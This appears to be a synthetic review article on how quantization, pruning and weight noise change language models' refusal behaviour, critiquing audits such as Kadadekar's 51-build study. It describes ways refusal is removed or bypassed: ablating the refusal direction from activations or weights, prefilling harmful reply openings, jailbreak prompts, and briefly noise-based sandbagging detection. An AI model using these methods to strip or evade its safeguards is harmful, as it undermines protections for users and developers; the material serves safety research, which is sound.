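# What quantization, pruning and weight noise do to a language model's safety behaviour

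## Compression, weight noise and how their effects on safety are measured

Quantization, pruning and weight noise change a language model's weights after training. Developers use quantization and pruning to make models smaller and faster, while researchers add weight noise mostly as an experiment. The developer may already have tested the model for safety before these changes, and researchers have begun to ask whether the changes weaken refusals and other trained safety behaviour more than they weaken ability. A smaller line of work uses noise to find out whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on an evaluation.

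### Weights, activations and safety training

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. When a prompt arrives, the program converts it into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes on the result. These intermediate results are called activations, and they differ from prompt to prompt. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

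A chat model gains most of its ability in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it on example conversations and on ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful ones. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this second stage by giving 330 harmful instructions to the pre-trained and chat versions of two models. Meta's Llama-2-7B produced harmful output in 68.6% of cases before safety training and in none after it. For Google's Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. Most experiments on compression measure a closely related number, the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines.

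Models are compressed mostly to save memory. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *GPTQ* that GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up 326 gigabytes, more than the largest single graphics processor could hold. Smaller models also benefit from compression. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) made 13 compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A popular 4-bit version was 69% smaller than the original and generated 5.1 tokens per second on a server's CPUs, compared with the original's 2.8. It averaged 69.15 over five benchmarks, compared with 69.47 for the original.

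Kaya (2026) writes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the model the developer evaluated. A third party often makes these copies with a single command, and usually only their capability is checked, according to the paper. Kadadekar (2026) similarly writes in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* that people often screen compressed models for quality first and test safety later, if at all. Each combination of compression method and settings produces a separate build, and a safety result for the original model does not automatically carry over to it.

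### Rounding, pruning and noise

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits by rounding each to one of a few allowed values. Four bits can encode 16 values. An older 4-bit format in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, stores each weight as a whole number from -8 to 7, and each block of weights shares a step size. If the step size is 0.1, the allowed values run from -0.8 to 0.7. To store a weight of 0.234, the program divides it by the step size, which gives 2.34, and rounds to 2. When the model runs, the program multiplies 2 by the step size and gets 0.2. The rounding error, the quantized weight minus the original, is -0.034.

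For weights inside the range, the rounding error is at most half a step. If the errors spread evenly between -0.05 and 0.05, their variance is the step squared divided by 12, so the typical (root-mean-square) error is the step divided by the square root of 12, here about 0.029. An extra bit doubles the number of levels and roughly halves that error. Errors can be larger for weights outside the range. For example, a weight of 0.78 would round to 8, a code that does not exist, so the program clips it to 0.7 and the error is -0.08. The largest weight in a block sets the step, so one unusually large weight makes rounding coarser for every other weight in the block. Kurt therefore expects smaller blocks to give better quality at the same number of bits.

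The common methods differ in how they spread the error:

- Round-to-nearest treats every weight separately, as in the example.
- GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and, after each step, adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded so as to offset the error in the layer's output.
- AWQ, which Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, introduced, scales up the weights that meet the largest activations before rounding and scales the activations down to match, so that those weights suffer a smaller relative error.
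- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp and holds several families of rounding schemes. The best known are the K-quants, which, as *Llamas on the Web* (2026) explains, divide blocks of 256 weights into groups of 32 with a scale each. They also keep more bits for sensitive parts such as the attention layers, according to *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026).

GPTQ and AWQ both use a small sample of text when quantizing a model. GPTQ minimises the squared difference between a layer's output before and after rounding on that sample, and this objective doesn't include refusal. If the sample contains no harmful requests, an error that matters only for such requests has almost no effect on the objective. Lin and colleagues also showed that the damage from rounding can depend heavily on which weights are rounded. When they rounded OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, to 3 bits, its perplexity (a measure of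 how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Leaving the 1% of weight channels with the largest activations unrounded brought it back to 11.39, while leaving a random 1% unrounded gave 24.23.

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to make it smaller or faster. If a pruning method removed the weight of 0.234, the change would be -0.234, about seven times the error from rounding it to 0.2, but the weights it kept would not change. Pruning and quantization overlap slightly, since 4-bit rounding with a step of 0.1 also turns a weight of 0.03 into zero.

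Weight noise consists of random numbers that a researcher adds once to the weights, which then stay fixed while the model runs. To make the noise about as large as the rounding error in the example, the researcher would draw the numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.029. With activation noise, the researcher instead adds random numbers to the activations while the model runs, usually drawing new ones at each step. Rounding error is similar in size to weight noise, but it is not random, because the same weights and settings always produce the same errors.

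### Why refusal might be fragile

Two findings about the inside of chat models lead many researchers to expect that small changes will hurt refusal first.

The refusal direction is a direction in a model's activations that controls whether the model refuses. At each token, the activations form a list of several thousand numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a particular mix of the numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the refusal direction in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer and at each token position between the instruction and the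 reply, which gave a set of candidate directions. They kept the candidate that best switched refusal off and on in a separate set of prompts while disturbing the model least.

To switch refusal off, they subtracted from every activation its component along the chosen direction. If x is the activation and r is the direction at unit length, the new activation is x − r(r·x). The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but refusals fell sharply after this change. When the direction was added to the activations instead, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

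The same subtraction can be made permanent by editing the weights, which makes the finding relevant to compression. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before the edit and 79.8 after it. On school mathematics problems, it scored 91.2 before and 90.8 after. Scores fell consistently across models only on a test of truthfulness, some of whose questions border on topics that models refuse. So refusal can largely disappear with little change in measured ability. How much of it disappears depends on the model and the setting. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of the requests in a standard set when it ran without its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but with only 22.6% when it ran with the prompt.

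Later work has qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, though pushing a model along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal, and by Zhao and colleagues, who separated a model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse.

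I would not be safe, however, to infer from any of this that rounding must damage refusal.

The edit that removed refusal shows that a small change is enough when it targets the refusal direction. Rounding error isn't targeted this way, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random change typically has a component of only 1/64 of its length along any given direction. Experiments are needed to show whether an untargeted change of ordinary size also removes refusal.

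The other finding is that a model that has learned little more than how to open a refusal can look almost as safe as a fully trained one. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of their harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the pre-trained model, which has had no safety training, to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful output dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%.

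To see whether real safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the chat and pre-trained models at each position of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. This leaves the chat models vulnerable when someone else writes the start of their answer. As the researchers supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

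This plausibly explains how rounding could make a model lose refusals. If a model is nearly undecided between "I cannot" and "Sure", a slight change in the weights can change the first token, and the rest of the reply tends to follow. The same kind of change can also turn a compliant opening into a refusal, and audits of quantized models disagree about the direction of the effect. The concentration of safety training's effects in the first tokens can also vary with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order in which models saw their training examples. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe reply, the resulting models suppressed the text about 2.7 times as strongly as models with standard training did.

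### Comparing a loss of safety with a loss of ability

Claiming that safety degrades more than capability requires a common scale for the two losses, and no natural one exists. In a hypothetical example, modifying a model lowers its refusal rate from 95% to 80% and its score on a four-option multiple-choice test from 60% to 58%. Random guessing would score 25% on that test, so the original model scored 35 points above chance.

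| Way of counting the loss | Refusal rate, 95% to 80% | Test score, 60% to 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 | 2 |
| Share of the starting value | 15.8% | 3.3% |
| Share of the margin above guessing | no agreed equivalent | 5.7% (2 of 35) |

Refusal loses more by every available measure here, so the choice of scale hardly matters. When the losses are closer, a reader could honestly report either as the larger, depending on the scale. For example, if refusal falls from 95% to 90% and the test score falls from 40% to 37%, refusal has lost more in points (5 against 3), but the test score has lost more as a share of its starting value (7.5% against 5.3%). The test score has also lost a fifth of its margin above guessing.

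The empty cell in the table is a problem because refusal has no guessing rate. The obvious substitute is the share of harmless replies a model gives to harmful instructions before safety training, but that isn't zero. For the pre-trained Llama-2-7B, it was about 31%.

Ability, like safety, is not a single quantity. In Kurt's most aggressive 3-bit build, the score on school mathematics fell from 77.6 to 68.3, while the score on a test of common sense fell only from 72.5 to 71.9. A 5-point fall in refusal would be smaller than the loss in mathematics but much larger than the loss in common sense. Other experiments don't use test scores at all. Kaya measures ability by the probability that a build assigns to the original model's harmless replies, which can't be converted into points of refusal. Kadadekar scores quality mainly by similarity to reference texts and by coherence, and flags builds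 that keep quality within 2 points of the original while refusal falls by 10 or more. This is a sensible way to decide which builds need a safety test, but it is weaker support for a general claim that safety is more fragile than ability, because a point of text similarity is not equivalent to a point of refusal.

Ceiling effects distort the comparison further. Many chat models refuse nearly every request in the standard sets of plainly harmful prompts, so their refusal rate has almost no room to rise. If a disturbance reverses the outcome on a random 10% of prompts, a model that starts at 95% refusal drops to 86%, because most of the reversed outcomes were refusals. A model that starts at 55% drops only to 54%. The same disturbance therefore looks like an erosion of safety only in the first model.

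A refusal rate near 100% can also hide damage. If a model's probability of refusing falls from 99.9% to 70% on every prompt, and the program always picks the most likely reply, the measured refusal rate stays the same. With harder prompts, such as jailbreaks (requests worded to get around refusal), the rate has room to rise or fall. Tests of over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request, are also necessary because a model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate.

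The outcomes on individual prompts can change even when the overall rate of harmful replies stays about the same. When Kaya compared Llama-3.2-3B with an almost identical 8-bit build, the judged outcome differed on 10.1% of prompts, a share called the label churn, but the overall rate of harmful replies moved by only 1.2 points, which is within chance. A handful of prompts that a model refused before quantization and answered afterwards is therefore poor evidence of an effect on safety. Small test sets also give imprecise rates: with 100 prompts and a true refusal rate of 80%, the measured rate has a standard error of 4 points.

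Measuring refusal also requires a way to decide which replies count as refusals. The simplest is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues did this, but warned that it does not show whether a reply is coherent or harmful. They also used a second model to judge whether replies were harmful. The two methods can err in opposite directions when compression or noise has badly damaged a model. Gibberish contains no stock phrase, so the phrase search counts it as a failure to refuse, while the second model would probably rate it as safe.

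Automatic judges make mistakes on coherent text too. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which build had written them, and an automatic judge agreed with 78% to 90% of the labels, depending on the model. The judge's errors were mostly failures to flag harm. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, the judge marked 21.1% of replies as harmful, while Kaya marked 38.3%. Many of the disputed replies had begun to comply when they were cut off at the 128-token limit. Such errors do not cancel out when builds are compared. For this model, the estimated effect of 4-bit quantization was 6.2 points from the judge's labels and 19.4 from Kaya's, though the latter estimate has a wide margin of error and relies on a single annotator.

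Kadadekar used Claude Sonnet 4 as a second automatic judge to relabel 11,470 items, and it agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them. This agreement makes it unlikely that the results depend on the quirks of one judge, but it cannot rule out a mistake that both judges make, such as passing a reply that starts to comply and then breaks off.

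## The audit of 51 model versions: quality held while refusal fell

Kadadekar compared 51 versions of six open-weight models and found nine in which text quality held while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. This is the strongest direct evidence that a version can pass a quality check after losing much of its tendency to refuse. Its strength depends on how one counts refusals and measures ability, and on a software difference between the originals and the versions that did worst.

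### How the audit worked

The six models come from four families: Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, Microsoft's phi-2 (2.7 billion weights) and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. Kadadekar ran them at up to seven GGUF levels, whose names give the approximate number of bits per weight: FP16 (the 16-bit original), Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M, Q3_K_S and Q2_K. The audit had no 16-bit version of the two 7B models, so it used Q8_0 as their baseline. In total there were 40 GGUF builds and 11 other 4-bit builds, five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ. A twelfth, phi-2 in AWQ, failed because the quantization tool did not support the model's architecture.

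Each build answered 735 quality prompts. Of these, 250 were tasks such as summarising, coding and creative writing, 285 were MMLU questions, and 200 came from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Kadadekar scored the written replies in three ways. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in the reply and the reference, ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, and coherence compares representations of whole sentences.

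The safety set had 468 prompts: 100 plainly harmful requests, 120 jailbreak prompts, 50 questions that invite common falsehoods and 198 questions that test for social bias. The refusal rate covers the first two groups, 220 prompts in all. Each model always picked its most likely next token, so every prompt produced one reply.

Kadadekar calls a build "hidden-danger" if its BERTScore is at most 2 points below the baseline while refusal is down by at least 10 points. If BERTScore falls by 2 to 5 points, the build is a near case. Builds that lose both quality and refusal are less worrying, because a quality check catches them.

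### The builds that failed

Nine builds met the rule and one came near it. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ builds. The table adds a second measure of refusal, taken from a judge model's labels in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026). *Technical Report 134 v3* covers the same 51 builds and has not been peer reviewed. All figures are changes in percentage points from the model's baseline.

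| Build | BERTScore | Refusal, by phrase search | Refusal, by judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B GPTQ | +8.49 | -68.18 | -44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B AWQ | +8.27 | -61.82 | -37.4 |
| phi-2 GPTQ | +3.21 | -55.45 | -28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B AWQ | -0.83 | -22.73 | -22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B GPTQ | 0.00 | -20.91 | -21.8 |
| Mistral-7B AWQ | -1.46 | -15.91 | no separate figure |
| Llama-3.2-1B Q3_K_S | +0.98 | -13.64 | -3.6 |
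| Mistral-7B GPTQ | -0.26 | -12.27 | no separate figure |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q2_K | +2.39 | -12.27 | -3.7 |
| Mistral-7B Q2_K (near case) | -2.12 | -11.36 | -8.4 |

The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored higher than the original on BERTScore, but its refusal rate, measured by phrase search, fell from 93.6% to 25.5% (95% confidence interval 20.0% to 30.9%). Chance cannot explain a fall this large.

The remaining four AWQ and GPTQ builds also refused less. Under AWQ, Qwen2.5-1.5B's BERTScore fell by 13.7 points and its refusal rate by 24.5. Under GPTQ, they fell by 13.0 and 47.7 points. Both Qwen2.5-1.5B builds would have failed a quality check. Qwen2.5-7B lost about 14 points of refusal under AWQ and 19 under GPTQ. Kadadekar put neither 7B build in the hidden-danger or near class, so under the stated rule their BERTScore must have fallen by more than 5 points.

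Q4_K_M, the popular 4-bit GGUF format, did far better. The judged refusal rate changed by at most 2.73 points in any of the six models, and the largest change was a rise in phi-2, from 70.0% to 72.7%. Kadadekar still declines to call the format safe in general, because one of the six builds, phi-2, failed the audit's wider screen. According to Banterhearts, it failed because its truthfulness changed by 11 points. That change was an increase, measured on 50 questions, and is well within chance.

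Precision alone does not explain the gap between formats. Q3_K_S uses only about 3.5 bits per weight, compared with about 4 for AWQ and GPTQ and about 4.85 for Q4_K_M. Yet Llama-3.2-1B in Q3_K_S still refused 80.0% of harmful prompts, as measured by phrase search. Kadadekar did not measure whether the AWQ and GPTQ builds had larger rounding errors overall, a factor that later experiments control for.

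### How far the losses depend on the scorer

The refusal losses that define the hidden-danger class come from searching responses for about 15 stock phrases, which works badly for some models. Mistral-7B at Q8_0 refused 23.6% of harmful prompts according to the phrase search and 91.3% according to the judge. In *Technical Report 142*, a companion report on the same builds, the two measures differ by 64 to 71 points for Mistral at every GGUF level.

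With the judge's labels, the losses of the three worst builds are about a third to a half smaller but still large. Among the GGUF builds, Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S lost only 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-7B at Q2_K only 3.7, so neither would meet a 10-point threshold, and neither would the near case. Only AWQ and GPTQ builds clearly stay in the class.

The phrase search can also understate a loss. Kadadekar reports that the largest judged change was 56.82 points for AWQ and 51.36 for GPTQ. Both exceed every judged loss among the four smaller models, so they must come from the 7B models. They must also be losses, because the 7B baselines of 91.3% and 99.8% leave no room for a rise that large. At least one 7B model therefore lost more than half its refusals, although the phrase search showed a loss of less than 20 points.

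For Llama-3.2-3B at Q4_K_M, the measured change in refusal depends heavily on the scorer. By phrase search, the refusal rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4%, while BERTScore fell by 0.89. This puts the build on the boundary of the hidden-danger rule, though Kadadekar does not list it. The judge scored the model at 100% before and after quantization, and at all seven GGUF levels, including the 2-bit one, so it may have been too lenient to register any damage.

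The Llama originals and their AWQ and GPTQ versions also appear to have had different judges. Kadadekar names Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, as the main judge. According to Banterhearts, however, Qwen2.5-7B judged the first wave of GGUF replies, which included both Llama models, and Gemma later re-judged only the two 7B models from that wave. Gemma judged all the AWQ and GPTQ builds. If Qwen was more lenient than Gemma, the judged losses for the four Llama AWQ and GPTQ builds are too large. The 28.1-point loss in phi-2 is unaffected, since Gemma judged both versions.

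Kadadekar checked the first labels with Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with them on 91.1% of the plainly harmful requests, 86.1% of the jailbreak prompts, 98.0% of the bias questions and 73.8% of the truthfulness questions. Overall agreement was 89.9%, which gives a kappa of 0.873 after correcting for chance, where 1 would be perfect. Claude was stricter mainly about replies that gave harmful content with a disclaimer attached.

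Kadadekar adds that none of the ten builds changed class after the relabelling. This is hard to interpret, because two of the nine hidden-danger builds lost less than 4 points on the original judge's labels. The classes seem to rest on the phrase search, and if so, a second judge could not have changed them. The paper does not list the ten losses under Claude's labels, which would be more informative. No human labelled any replies, so harm of the kind Kaya found by hand could have gone unnoticed.

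### Whether ability really held

BERTScore and ROUGE-L are weak measures of ability because a wrong answer can closely resemble the reference text, and a correct answer in different words can score badly. Some of the gains are also implausibly large. Rounding a model's weights shouldn't double the quality of its writing, but ROUGE-L for Llama-3.2-1B rose from 0.266 to 0.524 under AWQ and 0.539 under GPTQ.

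Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), which covers quality in the same builds, attributes these gains to degenerate output that happens to match the references. About 15% of four-word sequences in the GPTQ build's output were repeats, compared with 0.4% in the original's. Banterhearts' safety report instead attributes the gains to the models writing fluent harmful content rather than short refusals. That can't be right, because the quality scores come from a separate set of ordinary tasks.

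Banterhearts gives MMLU and ARC scores for individual builds, which Kadadekar's paper omits. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after quantization for eight of the ten failing builds. Scores for the other two, Mistral's AWQ and GPTQ builds, were still pending.

| Build | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B GPTQ | 31.2 → 33.3 | 44.0 → 37.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B AWQ | 31.2 → 43.5 | 44.0 → 45.5 |
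| phi-2 GPTQ | 38.9 → 54.4 | 8.0 → 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B AWQ | 54.7 → 63.5 | 70.5 → 70.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B GPTQ | 54.7 → 53.0 | 70.5 → 66.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Q3_K_S | 31.2 → 26.3 | 44.0 → 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q2_K | 73.7 → 64.9 | 89.0 → 83.5 |
| Mistral-7B Q2_K (near case) | 58.9 → 55.1 | 72.0 → 65.5 |

The GGUF builds in the table did lose ability. Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S fell to 24.5% on ARC, about the score expected from guessing among four options, and Qwen2.5-7B at Q2_K lost 8.8 points on MMLU. The judge found almost no loss of refusal in either build, so they look more like cases where ability fell while refusal held.

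Among the AWQ and GPTQ builds, the Llama-3.2-3B pair gives the most believable support for Kadadekar's claim. The GPTQ version lost 1.7 points on MMLU and 4.0 on ARC, both within the margin of error for tests of this size, while its refusal rate fell by about 21 points according to both scorers. The AWQ version lost half a point on ARC, and its refusal rate fell by about 23 points.

The phi-2 scores are much harder to believe. The original scored 8% on ARC, far below chance, which suggests that the scoring program failed to parse its answers. The GPTQ build scored 71%. Banterhearts concludes that quantization changed the format of the answers rather than the model's knowledge. If so, the original's true ability is unknown, and the scores can't show whether the GPTQ build kept it. The 12.3-point MMLU gain in the AWQ version of Llama-3.2-1B probably has a similar cause.

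Relying on BERTScore to measure quality also hides a case where quality fell while refusal rose. Kadadekar defined a class for builds that lose at least 5 points of quality and gain at least 5 points of refusal, and found none. But Llama-3.2-3B at Q3_K_S refused 95.0% of harmful prompts, as measured by phrase search, up from 76.4%, while its MMLU score fell from 54.7% to 43.5%. It wasn't included in the class because its BERTScore had fallen by only 3.9 points.

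### Different software for the originals and the failing builds

Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds, including the baselines, in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp. The AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, a Hugging Face library, so comparing them with their baselines changes the software as well as the weights. Banterhearts acknowledges this and says that a controlled comparison isn't feasible because the formats need different programs. But the unquantized models can also run in Transformers, which would provide a simple control. If they refused as often there as in Ollama, the software would be unlikely to explain the differences in refusal.

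The software could affect the results through the chat template, the set of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Ollama normally adds the template automatically, while a Transformers script adds it only if the programmer includes that step. Without the template, a chat model may continue the user's text instead of answering it, which could lower refusal and change how it formats its answers. This is a conjecture, but it would explain several odd results. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose AWQ and GPTQ builds had BERTScores close to that of the 2-bit version but scored 67.5% and 70.0% on ARC, compared with 37.0% for the 2-bit version.

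Poor quantization is another possible explanation. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds used default settings and 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so little in the sample would have led the methods to preserve refusal. The repetitive output of the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B also suggests damage. But a badly damaged model would be unlikely to gain 30 points on a science test, so poor quantization can't be the whole explanation. Many published builds use similar settings, according to Banterhearts, so the results could still apply to models that people download.

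The audit supports the claim that some 4-bit builds of models with up to 7.6 billion weights refused far less than their originals, and that several of them would have passed a check of text quality. It doesn't establish that AWQ or GPTQ caused the whole drop in refusals. Kadadekar notes that it also doesn't cover larger models, long conversations or languages other than English.

### Why the correlations change sign

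Kadadekar also tested whether quality and safety change together as a model is compressed, by correlating a quality measure with a safety measure across each model's builds. A positive correlation means that the two fall together, so a drop in quality would signal a drop in safety. For all 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive for at least one model and negative for at least one other.

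The results for individual models show why. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AWQ, GPTQ and 2-bit builds lost both BERTScore and refusals, and Banterhearts reports a correlation of +0.94 between the two. In Llama-3.2-1B, the AWQ and GPTQ builds gained BERTScore while losing most of their refusals, and the correlation was -0.28. For phi-2, it was -0.69.

Pooling the models combines these patterns into a single correlation that doesn't describe any of them. Across 41 builds, before the 7B AWQ and GPTQ results were available, the pooled correlation between BERTScore and refusal was +0.12. Without the 2-bit builds it was -0.20, and without Llama-3.2-1B it was +0.49. Depending on which builds were in the sample, a developer who looked only at the pooled figure could conclude that quality predicts safety, the opposite, or nothing.

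However, each correlation rests on only a handful of builds, so its sign can easily be accidental. If quality and safety were unrelated, each of the six models would be equally likely to show a positive or negative correlation, and all six would agree only 2 times in 64. About 35 of the 36 pairs would then have mixed signs by chance alone. The observed 36 out of 36 is a good reason not to use quality as a stand-in for safety, but it does not show that the relationship reverses from one model to another. Kadadekar likewise calls the result a directional screen and puts more weight on the individual failing builds.

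### Looking inside the failing builds

To look for a cause, Kadadekar used the Transformers library to examine the activations of 17 models: the six originals and the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Quantization barely changed the orientation of the refusal direction, which should have shifted if quantization had destroyed it. The cosine between the original and quantized directions (1 if identical, 0 if perpendicular) stayed above 0.97 in every build, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 14 degrees. The angle was no larger in the hidden-danger builds than in the others.

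A model can keep its refusal direction and still stop refusing if harmful prompts no longer push its activations far enough in that direction. The cosine doesn't measure the size of that push, which Kadadekar names as something to test next. The result would also be consistent with a software difference having caused the fall in refusals, because this test ran the originals and the quantized builds in the same program.

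Two other probes failed to separate the hidden-danger builds from the rest, though with 17 models only a large difference would have been visible. One measured how uncertain each model was about the first token of its reply, since Qi and colleagues' work suggests that the first few tokens are a weak point. The other measured changes in the model's confidence.

The last probe examined individual neurons. Kadadekar labelled a neuron "safety-associated" if it was among the 5% in its layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others (p < 0.000001), but the ratio was about the same in builds that failed and builds that did not (p = 0.979). Extra error in these neurons may contribute to a loss of refusal, but it can't explain why only some builds fail.

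### The refusal-template index

Changes in the wording of refusals were a better guide to falling refusal rates. The original Llama-3.2-1B usually began its refusals with "I can't assist with". Builds that refused less often than their originals tended to use their standard opening less, vary their wording more and write longer refusals. Across the 45 builds other than the baselines, the change in the share of refusals with a unique opening correlated at -0.78 with the change in refusal rate.

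Kadadekar combined four such changes into the Refusal Template Stability Index:

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ is the size of one change, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the audit. The four changes are in the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share with a unique opening, the overall variety of openings and the average length of a refusal. Each weight w is proportional to the strength of the correlation between that change and the loss of refusal. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, the share with a unique opening rose by 40.5 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The build scored 0.43, which is in the high-risk band.

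With a cutoff of 0.10, the index classed 23 of the 45 builds as low-risk and flagged the other 22 for safety testing. Those 22 included all ten hidden-danger and near cases. The best single feature, the share of unique openings, flagged nine of the ten when its low-risk group was the same size.

The index has not been tested on new data. Kadadekar chose its features, weights and cutoff using the same builds the index was then used to classify. As a partial check, Kadadekar removed one build at a time, recalculated the weights from the other 44, scored the missing build and got the same result. But other builds of the same model stayed in the data each time, and the features and cutoff did not change. Kadadekar therefore recommends recalibrating the index before using it elsewhere.

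The index may also succeed partly because it predicts the phrase search's mistakes. When a model rewords its refusals, the search misses more of them, so the measured refusal rate falls even if the model is still refusing, and the index measures that same rewording. The index has limited practical value too, because calculating it requires collecting the build's replies to harmful prompts, and a judge model could score those replies directly.

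## Audits that found mixed or opposite effects

Kadadekar found mostly lost refusals, but other audits have found small losses, no change or even gains. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness compared with coarser compression, according to *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond Perplexity* (Zhichao Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested three models of the Llama-2 generation for toxic text, social bias and truthfulness. It found that extreme quantization caused unpredictable harm, which fell hardest on protected groups, according to *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025). That paper also cites Belkhiter and colleagues (2024), who found that quantized models resisted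 complex jailbreaks better.

These early results suggested that 4-bit quantization did little harm to safety and might occasionally improve it. But many of the tests used multiple-choice questions, which don't measure refusal.

### No quantization method was safest for every model

Kharinaev and colleagues built a harder test with open-ended questions. They took questions from XSafety, asked GPT-4o how likely a model would be to decline each one, and kept those that scored above 50%. They then removed poor questions by hand, which left 1,067. Google's Gemma 2 27B judged whether each reply was safe. Five linguists also labelled replies from several versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and the judge agreed with them 92% of the time. The linguists agreed with one another only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.623, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

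The audit compared four quantization methods. QUIK resembles AWQ but leaves the most sensitive parts of the weights unrounded. QuIP# and AQLM use vector quantization, which replaces each group of weights with the closest entry in a list. The table shows the percentage of replies that the judge considered safe.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
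| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The test had enough questions that this reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The number of bits didn't determine safety either, since Llama was about as safe in 2-bit AQLM as in 4-bit AWQ. A revision of the study covers 66 quantized versions and again finds no consistently best method.

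Some of these safety losses came with a loss of ability. Mistral's QUIK build answered 51.9% of HotPotQA's factual questions correctly, compared with 71.8% for the original, so its lower safety score looks like part of general damage. Llama's AWQ build is a better example of safety falling further than ability, since it lost 3.6 points of safety but only 1.2 points on HotPotQA.

The audit also included a version of Llama with its refusal direction removed. Its share of safe replies fell by almost 30 points, to 63.3%, while the worst quantized Llama lost less than 9 points. The edited model and the original both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, so this kind of test can completely fail to detect a loss of refusals.

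### Refusal, deception and instruction-following changed separately

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) measured several behaviours in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and found that they did not decline together. The researchers gave the model five worked examples before each request, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the replies. Each figure below is a percentage of 300 prompts.

| Version | Follows explicit instructions | Handles real users' requests | Complies with deceptive requests | Fulfils harmful requests |
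|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 83.3 | 66.0 | 42.7 | 14.7 |
| 8-bit | 80.3 | 62.7 | 47.0 | 13.3 |
| AWQ | 77.7 | 62.3 | 45.3 | 11.0 |
| Other 4-bit (INT4) | 82.3 | 57.7 | 53.7 | 19.0 |

The AWQ build's instruction-following declined the most, but it fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original. The INT4 build followed explicit instructions almost as well as the original, but it fulfilled more harmful requests and complied with more deceptive ones. It also scored 8.3 points lower on real users' requests, so it lost some ability as well as some of its safeguards.

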